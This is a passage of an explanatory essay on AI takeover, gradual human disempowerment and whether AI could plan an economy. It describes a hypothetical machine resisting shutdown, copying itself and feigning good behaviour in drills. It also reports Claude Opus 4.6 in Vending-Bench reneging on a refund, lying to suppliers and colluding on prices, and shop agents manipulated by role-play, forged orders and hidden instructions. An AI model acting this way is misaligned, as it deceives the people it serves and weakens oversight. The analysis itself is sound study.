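A gap that matters more for the question of government is that "power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve things, whereas a ruler has power over other people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would have to be true for AI's gain in power to become a loss for humans. A machine that refuses to be dismissed and then moves to a data centre in the desert has kept its options open without governing anyone. The theorem supports a prediction of machine rule only if the machine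 also wants things that people control and can get them more easily by overruling people than by paying them.

### Pinker and LeCun

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun object that people who worry about a machine seeking control confuse intelligence with motivation. Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and says that this ability does not supply the end. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people want to dominate one another because natural selection favoured that wish in our ancestors, who lived in groups where rank mattered. A machine that did not evolve this way need not want to dominate anyone.

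This argument works well against Turing, who in 1951 moved directly from machines surpassing us to machines taking control, but it works poorly against Omohundro, whose argument doesn't require a wish to dominate. Stuart Russell's usual reply is that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that an engineer would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

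By that point LeCun and Russell were disagreeing about how hard the safeguards would be to build, rather than about instincts. LeCun expects it to be fairly easy and Russell doesn't, and we can't tell from the theorem or the history of apes who is right.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith makes the difficulty of safeguards one step in a longer argument, which he designed so that it would not depend on treating machines as perfect maximisers. Besides having the abilities that bring power, the systems he considers make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

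| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

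Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He published the estimate in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. A small change in his views would be enough for that, since doubling either of the 40 per cent figures doubles the total. He called the original number highly unstable, and it is best read as a record of which steps he doubted most. LeCun would put the third figure far lower, and Yudkowsky close to 100 per cent.

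Carlsmith also explains that a machine that sought power would differ from other technological disasters because it would adapt to each attempt to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not spread on purpose.

### Living alongside a machine with other goals

Even if a machine's goals clash with ours, fighting us might not be worth it. Some people argue from biology that animals with conflicting interests mostly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people mostly respond by swimming somewhere else. People mostly ignore plankton. On this view, greater intelligence gives no reason to expect a worse outcome, because it makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as conquest.

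This is a useful reminder that catastrophe is only one of several possible outcomes, but the numbers are misleading. We ignore most species because they have nothing we want. Where people and wild mammals wanted the same land, the mammals usually lost it. Some kinds of avoidance also require a greater sacrifice from a more intelligent machine. A machine that avoids people by leaving them their farmland gives up whatever it could have produced there, and that loss grows as the machine becomes more productive.

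People also differ from plankton in that they can switch a machine off or build a rival to it. As long as they can do both, a machine cannot safely ignore them, and it would have a reason to bargain with them but also a reason to disarm them.

### What an indifferent machine would govern

A machine that cared nothing for people would have little reason to run most of an economy. It would gain nothing by setting the pension age or deciding which towns get a hospital. If it wanted electricity and metals, it could take over power stations and mines and leave parliaments to divide up what was left. People could still elect their governments, but those governments would have no say over how much the machine took.

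By this reference's definition, such a machine would govern only the resources it took. It would have reason to extend its rule if it still needed human labor or feared human interference. If it needed people to work in the mines, it would have to make sure they had food, roads and a reason to work, and the more it needed from them, the more of the economy it would have to manage. If it feared interference, it would want a veto over a few human activities, such as building computers or shutting off the electricity, rather than control of the whole economy.

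An indifferent machine that sought control would probably govern much less than Son's fish-keeper does, at least once it could mine its own metals. Comprehensive machine government, including the running of pensions and hospitals, is more likely to come about because people asked for it.

### Handing over one job at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the other route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of ordinary improvements in AI, even if no machine ever tried to take power. They later published a peer-reviewed conference version and described this as an existential risk in its title.

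Their argument begins with why these institutions serve people as well as they do. People exert some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They have the rest because the institutions do not work without them. Firms have to offer wages that somebody will accept. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and has trouble collecting taxes or fighting wars if too many of them refuse to cooperate.

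AI becomes cheaper than workers at some tasks, then at most. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so firms give less weight to what people want. Managers also begin to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each price will lose sales to one that doesn't.

The state then gets more of its revenue from firms that run on AI and less from wages. If wages and workers' spending once supplied 80 per cent of its revenue and now supply 20, a general strike that would once have bankrupted it is now an inconvenience. AI can also staff its offices and police its streets. Officials may still be kind to citizens, but schools and hospitals no longer produce enough taxpayers and recruits to justify their cost.

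People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting to limit what firms can do. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder as all the institutions changed together. Firms made rich by AI could pay for election campaigns, and AI could produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what voters want.

Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop handing decisions to AI. If a country that leaves most decisions to AI grows by 6 per cent a year and a more cautious neighbour grows by 3, the first country's economy will double in size relative to the second's in about 24 years. The neighbour's military leaders will notice the widening gap well before then. Every step towards AI control could be voluntary, and each minister and manager could be right that refusing would only have helped a rival.

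*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, suggests that people would compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI on its own. The first accountants to lose their jobs would then lose them to other accountants working with AI. That might make the process harder to recognise, because the winners at each stage would include people.

### Dependence and the power to take back

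People depend on many things that do not govern them. Residents of a large city could not live for long without the water company, but the city still controls it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People in that situation could still be numerous and prosperous, and could still hold formal authority.

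Oil states provide some evidence of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil, and recommends passing the tax while governments still have an incentive to do so. The comparison supports a narrower claim than people often make with it, because citizens can lose influence without becoming poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and very little political power. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. That is a reason for optimism about countries that settle the rules early, although Norway's government still needed Norwegians to drill, teach and serve in the army.

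*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI's income and give the money to workers who lose their jobs. It suggests that such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because an AI may not have leisure as an alternative to work. This would solve the income problem if votes still counted, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because they think governments listen to voters partly for reasons that AI would remove.

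### Firms that serve only one another

An economy might also stop serving people. In a 2016 blog post, *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement increases profits. A software-controlled investment fund buys the shares, and the customers are now firms that need batteries for their lorries. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow very fast without benefiting anyone.

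The smallest version has two firms. One uses robots to mine metal and make steel, and the other uses the steel to make mining robots. Each buys all of the other's output, and the pair could expand forever without a human customer.

Alexander himself raises the main difficulty, which is that firms begin by selling to people, or to other firms that do, so nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. Every chain of ownership should also end with a human shareholder. He thinks such a loop could form only by accident, through many layers of firms that each served the one before it imperfectly. If each layer did 99 per cent of what the previous one wanted, a hundred layers would leave about 37 per cent of the original purpose. A reader objected that robots could replace managers and investors but not consumers, since there are billions of people and some of them would own the first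 machines and be extremely rich.

The spread of over-copying software that Ely and Szentes described is an accident of this kind. In their model, the loop can arise without anyone wanting it, but there is still a rich owner, who would presumably notice his dividends falling. Whether he could do anything about it depends on how much control ownership still gives him by then. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had time to build an entire economy around lesser machines.

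### Whether owning capital would protect people

Many people expect that humans would live off their property, as landowners once lived off their tenants, but the history of landowners is discouraging. In 1750 the British aristocracy owned much of the country's most valuable capital and dominated Parliament. It could have used both to take ownership of the new industries. But other people often founded and ran the mills, mines and railways that produced the new wealth, and land became a small part of the economy. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation, without a revolution. Many of the aristocratic families stayed rich.

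Owners who repeatedly capture slightly less than all of the new wealth end up with a much smaller share of the economy. Suppose the economy replaces its capital every few years, and each time the existing owners keep 95 per cent of their previous share. If they start out owning everything, they own less than half after 14 rounds. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so an economic explosion would dilute human owners sooner.

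Owners also know less about a company than its managers do. Shareholders can dismiss the directors of an ordinary company, but they rely on those directors to tell them how it is doing. If the managers were machines that worked a thousand times faster than shareholders could read, the shareholders might be unable to check what they were told, and owning the company might mean little more than receiving whatever dividend the machines chose to pay.

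A weak point in this argument is that machines would have to own property to accumulate the missing 5 per cent, and the law does not currently let them. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, and without property rights for machines, or some way around the law, the same process would transfer wealth from some humans to others. Many owners would lose control of the economy but still become richer in absolute terms, so they could probably afford the rent.

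### A few people with all the machines

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks this transfer between humans is the real danger. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) opens with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. Most viewers think the yogurt represents AI, but Carvalho suggests it could equally represent the human elite that comes to control AI, a problem he calls "Humans vs Humans". He presents the scenario that follows as an unlikely worst case.

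It begins with competition between the United States and China. To stay ahead, a government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps to finance them and protects their secrets. The companies become closely tied to the security services and begin to buy up the rest of the economy. Other firms cut staff and reorganise around AI. They then have too few people to work without it, so the supplier can raise its prices and take most of their profits. A company that supplied a country's AI workers could stop work across the country by switching them off.

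On democracy, Carvalho follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that European elites gave up money and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent revolution. Unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. If robots ran the factories and AI helped to suppress protest, elites would have much less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. At the extreme, they might see no reason for everyone else to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

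Meanwhile, people might become less capable. Young people could stop learning skills that AI already had, and would have fewer skilled adults to learn from. Machines would then surpass humans sooner.

How much of this happens depends partly on whether the leading companies can keep competitors out. Carvalho wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. He accepts that if anyone can run advanced AI at home, no company can threaten to withdraw it. But he thinks the damage to democracy could still happen, since cheap AI would replace workers just as well as expensive AI.

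Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects something similar without a coup. As Qureshi summarises her view, elections, courts and the right to strike could all formally remain but stop having much effect.

In Carvalho's outcome, the elite rules, not the machines, as long as it can dismiss them. But he gives no reason why a few hundred people would be better than a few hundred million at supervising something cleverer than they are. They would face the same temptation to accept advice they could not check, with fewer colleagues to notice a mistake, and could end up holding formal authority while the machines made the decisions.

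### Whether people would resist

The main published criticism of these gradual scenarios is that the people in them hardly do anything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse: job losses weaken workers, which weakens democracy, which leads to more job losses. A sociologist would also expect feedback in the other direction, with people who lost their jobs forming unions, voting for new parties or attacking data centres. Even people who had not yet lost anything might act on their expectations, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Jedlička calls a sudden social break caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

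Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without opposition is improbable, but that doesn't make the decline itself improbable, because the opposition could lose. In Carvalho's history, nineteenth-century workers won votes and pensions by protesting while their employers still needed them. The same protests might have failed against employers who didn't. This suggests that resistance would have to come early, before most people had a personal reason to join it. An early and violent conflict could also persuade a government to rely on AI for its own protection.

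*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model of how firms would combine humans and AI as AI improves. If firms mix the two, the human share can fall gradually. But if some firms employ only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and wipe out the human firms all at once. Kulveit's process could therefore affect people suddenly, perhaps without warning, even if its causes are gradual.

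Wages may also mislead people in the model. In one example, AI makes firms larger, which at first makes human coordinators more valuable. Their wages rise, then fall as AI improves further. If the firms had not grown, those wages would have fallen from the start. Managers with rising pay would be unlikely to lead a protest, and they help decide how fast firms adopt AI.

### Telling the two routes apart

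Whether a machine seeks control of a central bank or is handed it, the result could look the same from outside, with the machine setting the rules and no vote able to remove it. The clearest way to tell the two apart is to order the machine to hand the job back. If people are ready to take over and the machine hides data, copies itself elsewhere or blocks the order, it is seeking control. If it complies and the payment system stops because nobody remembers how to run it, people have handed control over. A bank could find out which is happening, early enough to act, by working without the machine for one week every year.

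The gradual route would also leave records of contracts, redundancies and budget votes, all approved by people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy and its decisions passes from humans to AI. A falling share of income for workers, or a rising share of tax revenue from AI firms, would support their account even if every machine followed its instructions. A takeover, however, could happen with little change in either share.

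Both tests would fail to detect a patient machine that wanted control but waited for people to give it control, behaved perfectly in every drill, and recommended a little more automation each year. Auditors might detect it through its advice. They could give it problems to which they already knew the answer, including some where the best course was to hire more people and use the machine less. An honest adviser would recommend that course about as often as it was right.

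## Whether a machine could run an economy: the planning debate and experiments

A machine that seized an economy, or was handed it one job at a time, would still have to run it. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story *The Evitable Conflict*, machines do this well. Each of the world's four Regions has a giant computer, called a Machine, that works out what that Region's industries should produce. War and unemployment have ended, but small faults begin to appear. A steel company makes 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects that members of a movement hostile to the Machines are ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines have allowed for this and are causing the faults themselves, so that their opponents lose influential jobs but nobody suffers much.

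These Machines govern in practice, although they officially only advise and have no legal authority. A manager who ignores a Machine's advice achieves nothing, because the Machine includes his disobedience in its next calculation.

The story also contains a good argument against Asimov's picture. An official explains that a cotton company's buyers grade each bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it and touching it with their tongues. The Machines can't replace these buyers because nobody knows exactly what the buyers are testing, so nobody can supply the data. By then, economists had been arguing for thirty years about whether a planner could do without such knowledge.

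### Mises, Hayek and Lange

The economic calculation problem is the question of whether a central planner can gather and process the information it needs to allocate resources as well as market prices do. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace the debate to 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*.

Mises asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would take iron, coal, machines and many kinds of labour. To tell whether the savings exceed the costs, the planners need to express everything in one unit. In a market, money does this, because anyone who wants iron has to outbid others who could use it. If the state owns all the iron, nobody bids for it, so the planners might know exactly what people want to consume and still not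 know the cheapest way to produce it.

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to get a common unit without a market. His method, now called linear programming, finds the plan that produces the most from limited resources. It also gives each resource a "shadow price", the extra output that one more unit would allow. If another ton of iron would add 3 units of output and another hour of labour would add 0.1, a ton of iron is worth 30 hours of labour. The planners could then add up all the resources the railway needs, measured in hours of labour. Mises was therefore wrong that only a market can supply a common unit, but shadow prices are only as reliable as the data and the goal the planners start with.

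Friedrich Hayek, once a colleague of Mises in Vienna, doubted that a planner could gather the necessary facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that someone with all the facts could work out the best plan by logic, but argued that the facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free next week. Hayek argued that prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know about the mine.

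The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could copy this. In 1936 he proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up. By 1967 he believed the computer had settled the matter. In a passage that Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* reprints, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second and called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

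Lange's computer would deal with only the first of the planner's three obstacles, which are computing the plan, learning the local facts and wants that go into it, and giving people reason to report them truthfully.

### How the cost of computing grows

Linear programming becomes expensive quickly as the number of goods rises. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how long Soviet planners would have needed with a modern computer. If they must choose n quantities subject to m constraints, and will accept an error of ε, the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to:

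(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of goods, n, the computing time grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times as large then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to count each product separately in each place. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and a single plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million would only halve the time.

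Shalizi used the best guarantee on running time available in 2012. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song improved on it with a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. The method is still theoretical and is not used to plan factories, but even a small change in the exponent makes a large difference at this scale. The table applies each rate of growth to Shalizi's example, starting from one second for 12 million quantities.

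| Cost grows as | Time for 12 billion quantities |
|---|---|
| n^3.5 | about 1,000 years |
| n^2.37 | about 5 months |
| n log n | about 24 minutes |
| n | about 17 minutes |

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has long claimed that the computing time needed to plan an economy grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of products. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a program that starts with a target output for every product and repeatedly moves resources from industries that are ahead of their targets to industries that are behind. He estimated that planning a million-product economy would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which was feasible on the fastest computers of the time.

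This works because most goods are not ingredients of most other goods. According to P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell point out that nobody makes steel out of yogurt, so a planner can leave out most of the possible connections. Suppose mining a ton of coal takes 0.1 tons of iron, smelting a ton of iron takes half a ton of coal, and households want 100 tons of coal. Mining that coal takes 10 tons of iron, which takes 5 more tons of coal, which takes 0.5 tons more iron, and so on. The additions soon become negligible, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tons of coal and 10.5 tons of iron. A 2004 office computer balanced a simulated economy of a million industries in 68 seconds.

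Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott's calculation adds up the totals for a plan but doesn't choose the plan. The example has one way to smelt iron and a fixed demand for coal. Real planners have to decide whether to smelt with coal or electricity, and whether households should have more heat or more bicycles. Each choice changes the value of the others. Shalizi is right that Cockshott solved an easier problem, but planners would not need to solve the harder problem in full if they kept most current techniques and reconsidered a few thousand at a time.

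*Red Plenty Coda* (2012), drawing on the experience of economic modellers, points out that planners can also work with groups of goods. They could sort 12 million products into 3,000 groups of 4,000, divide resources among the groups, and then plan within each one. If the computation required grows as n^3.5, where n is the number of items planned together, planning for all the products at once would take nearly 500 million times as much computation. Grouping reduces the computation by ignoring differences between the products in a group when dividing resources, and Hayek had warned that such differences might be the ones that matter.

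Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, estimated a much longer time than Shalizi did. They calculated that a computer performing a quintillion operations a second would take 108,529 years to plan the distribution of 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon, among 8.2 billion people and firms. They assumed that each good could affect how much a person wants every other good, as owning a baseball affects the wish for a bat. But nobody's wish for a bat depends on 373 million things. If each good affected only a hundred others, the same calculation would take about eleven days.

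Fixed costs are a more serious difficulty. A plane from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger, so the planner has to decide whether to fly at all, and can't start with a hundredth of a flight and adjust. Three hundred such yes-or-no decisions have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the visible universe, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that economic calculation is undecidable, meaning that no computer program could answer correctly for every possible economy, though a planner has only one economy to run. A planner would also only need to do better than markets, which don't find the best combination of flights either.

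Greater intelligence should help most with computing, because a superintelligence would excel at inventing algorithms. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

### Facts and wants that nobody has recorded

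Some of Hayek's examples are less convincing now. Software tracks the space in ships' holds, and a planner with access to the records could fill it. Airbus has a database that lists every part in one of its airliners, though no employee knows them all. Cameras and sensors could record much more, perhaps including whatever the cotton buyers were feeling for. A superintelligence would also be better than any statistician at using details without lumping them together.

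Other knowledge does not exist until somebody makes a choice. A restaurant owner can't find out how many people will pay for a new dish by asking them, because they don't know either. In a similar example from Mises, a planner issues tobacco coupons that people can exchange for either cigars or cigarettes, and one may run out while the other piles up. He concluded that the planner would have to forbid the choice.

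A smarter planner could predict the choice better, or sell a few thousand cigars at different prices and see what happened. But if it sold them, it would be learning from a market in which it was the seller. Cockshott and Cottrell also want to keep a market for consumer goods and plan only the production that supplies it. Shalizi found no proposal for a feedback system as rich and easy to use as buying and selling.

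A planner also cannot work out how to weigh one person's wants against another's just by collecting more facts. To use linear programming, the planner must first specify how many towels are worth a nappy. Market prices give more weight to the wants of people with more money, which Shalizi regards as ugly. A planner has to choose a different weighting, and could not derive it even from a perfect forecast of everyone's wishes.

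### Reasons to report truthfully

Soviet factory managers often understated what they could produce, to get easy targets, and overstated what they needed. In a 2014 review of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, Scott Alexander wrote that when Moscow set targets by number, it was safer to make ten million bad products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. Alexander concluded from the novel that the Soviet economy suffered more from poor allocation than from poor incentives. But the two are hard to separate, since a planner can't send steel to the right factory if every factory claims to be short of it. Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners.

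Economists have found ways to make lying unprofitable in some situations. *Computational foundations of the human world*, a 2026 paper on societies as information processors, gives the example of a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a ton of steel is worth 80 to a factory. If the highest rival bid is 60, the factory pays 60 whether it bids 80 or 100, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is 90, a factory that bids 100 wins the steel but pays 90 for it and loses 10.

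The auction works only if the factory's managers care about the money they spend and the bidders don't collude. Soviet managers often didn't care, because the state would usually cover the losses. A superintelligence could invent better rules and catch many lies by comparing reports with electricity use or satellite images. Asimov's Machines dealt with dishonesty by predicting it. But if the planner uses what a manager tells it to raise next year's target, he has a reason to withhold information, however intelligent the planner is. The planner would have to promise not to use the information against him and convince him that it would keep the promise.

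### Planning for agents as clever as the planner

These arguments compare a future planner with today's economy, but anyone who could build the planner could also build traders, designers and managers of similar ability, which would make the economy more complicated. In Cwik and Engelhardt's calculation, the time needed to compute a plan grows in proportion to the number of buyers and to the square of the number of goods. If the 100 trillion agents in Masayoshi Son's forecast all bought things and each sold a different service, computing a plan would take more than a trillion times as long as it would if only people did so.

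Planning for so many agents would be easier than it sounds, because many would be copies of the same program and might be interchangeable. Agents could also send the planner complete records of their work, which people can't do. If the planner owned all the agents, planning for a billion of them might be easier than planning for a thousand cotton buyers.

If they belonged to competing firms, though, they would have the same reasons as Soviet managers to hide what they knew, and would be much better at it. They could also predict the planner's decisions and change their own before it finished planning. A superintelligence might be able to plan today's economy fairly easily, but not the economy that exists by the time it is built. Its success would depend on how far its ability exceeded that of the agents it planned for.

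### Cybersyn

Chile tried to manage industry by computer in the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising hundreds of firms, and in 1971 it asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. His system, Cybersyn, connected factories to the capital by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output and absences, and software on a mainframe computer checked them for unusual changes. The system alerted the factory first, and alerted more senior officials only if the problem lasted beyond an agreed time.

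*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes Cybersyn, Allende's project, as a feedback system that left decisions to people. It therefore needed little computing, and it gave much of the responsibility to what Hayek called the "man on the spot". Cybersyn did not solve equations for the whole economy, although Mises Wire presents it as Lange's idea put into practice.

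Project Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct about 200 trucks that were still running. The messages seem to have helped more than the software did, and we can't know how the government would have managed with telephones alone. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, before the system was complete. The project showed that a poor country could collect factory reports quickly, but not whether people would have kept reporting honestly once their careers depended on the reports.

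### A simulated planner against a simulated market

Fernández Salguero analysed a simulation that compared a planner and a market in the same imaginary economy of 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received inaccurate reports of demand, calculated what each sector should make, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms responded to prices over ten periods. The simulation scored each system on eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution, and combined the scores into a single loss, where lower is better. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a version of the market with better trading between sectors.

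Fernández Salguero then showed how much of this was built into the design. The planner knew which goods went into which others, while the firms didn't use that information. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm, so the market could hardly supply their goods. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero instead of calculating them. Sectors that exaggerated their needs did worse than honest ones, but the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration and penalties chosen in advance. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning that similar simulations can also have their results built in, including those in which the market wins.

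### Learned taxes

A machine could also govern without planning production. Shalizi observed that central banks are planners of a kind, since they set certain prices, but avoid the computing problem by leaving almost everything else to the market. A machine that set taxes and interest rates could do the same, and it would still have the final say over the rules.

In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested such a machine in *The AI Economist*. Simulated workers, some better at building than others, gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. Another program set the income tax for each bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned by trial and error to earn more for less effort, while the tax program learned to increase equality multiplied by total output.

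The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher on balancing equality and output than a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and also beat a version of the American tax schedule and no tax at all. They did so even though the simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating years of high and low income. But when people recruited online played a simplified version of the simulation, the learned taxes did only about as well as Saez's formula, so much of their advantage apparently depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

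Seth Karten and colleagues at Princeton replaced those workers with language models in *LLM Economist* (2025). They gave up to 100 models the backgrounds of imaginary Americans, based on census data, and had another model propose tax rates. They reported better results than with Saez's formula, and further gains when the simulated citizens could vote. The models playing taxpayers respond to arguments and incentives in more varied ways than the house-building workers did, but only evidence from real taxpayers can show whether people would respond the same way.

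### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a learned rule on people from the start. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four play an investment game online. One player often received more money than the others. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. If the rule split the fund equally, a player would get back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so selfish players would keep their money even though the group would be richer if everyone contributed.

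Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to behave and vote like people, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. Human players tried the AI's rule and a rival one, then voted on which to use in a final round. Majorities chose the AI's rule over an equal split, a rule that paid players according to the amount they contributed, and one based only on the share of their money each player gave.

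The winning rule mostly rewarded people for the share of their own money that they contributed. Someone who gave 4 coins out of 4 could get more back than someone who gave 5 out of 10. Players who gave less than about half of their money got almost nothing back. The rule won votes partly because it discouraged free riders, which left more for everyone else.

People decided what counted as success through their votes, and they could have rejected the program's rule. In the terms of the interest-rate example, the program was closer to an adviser than a ruler. Koster and colleagues warned that a rule designed to win majorities could neglect minorities.

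In 2025 they reported a follow-up in Nature Communications, in which a program shared out a common pool of money among players who could either pay it back with interest or keep it. The program learned to give generously when the pool was full and to give less, for a while, to players who kept the money. This sustained the pool better than simpler rules did. The researchers then studied what the program had learned and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred that version. At least in a small game, people could use a strategy based on what a machine had learned without leaving the decision to the machine.

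### Shops run by AI

In more recent experiments, AI systems have run a business rather than set policy. In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves.

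Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but ran the business badly. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

By December 2025 Anthropic had given Claudius newer models, records of stock and customers, and a rule that it must check costs and delivery times before promising anything. Most of the weekly losses disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI manager, which seems to have helped much less than the new procedures because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

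The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom that month. One reporter sent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it began giving snacks away. Others forged a decision by the company's board. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Soviet planners had been vulnerable to the same kind of deception, as managers lied to them to get more steel.

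Simulation allows a fairer comparison between models. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for months. The best model of the time finished with $2,218 on average, and the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. In one, the model treated the $2 daily fee as fraud and tried to report it to the FBI. Running out of memory did not seem to cause these collapses.

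A harder version followed in November 2025, with customers who complain and dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader. It estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

Opus 4.6 made some of its profit dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about its other offers. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in a real shop. The price-fixing also matters for the planning debate, because if AI sellers learn to collude, buyers will no longer be able to learn from prices what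 Hayek thought they could.

### A marketplace of agents

In November 2025 Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated town for studying how AI agents deal with one another. In it, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses such as restaurants. Each customer wanted particular things, for instance a certain dish and a place to park. The researchers compared the purchases with the best ones the agents could have made.

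The strongest models came close to the best result when the search tool showed them suitable businesses. They did much worse when they had to search for themselves, and more options often made their choices worse. All the models tended to take the first acceptable offer. Answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Some models believed false claims about awards, and a few sent money to fraudulent sellers who hid instructions in their messages.

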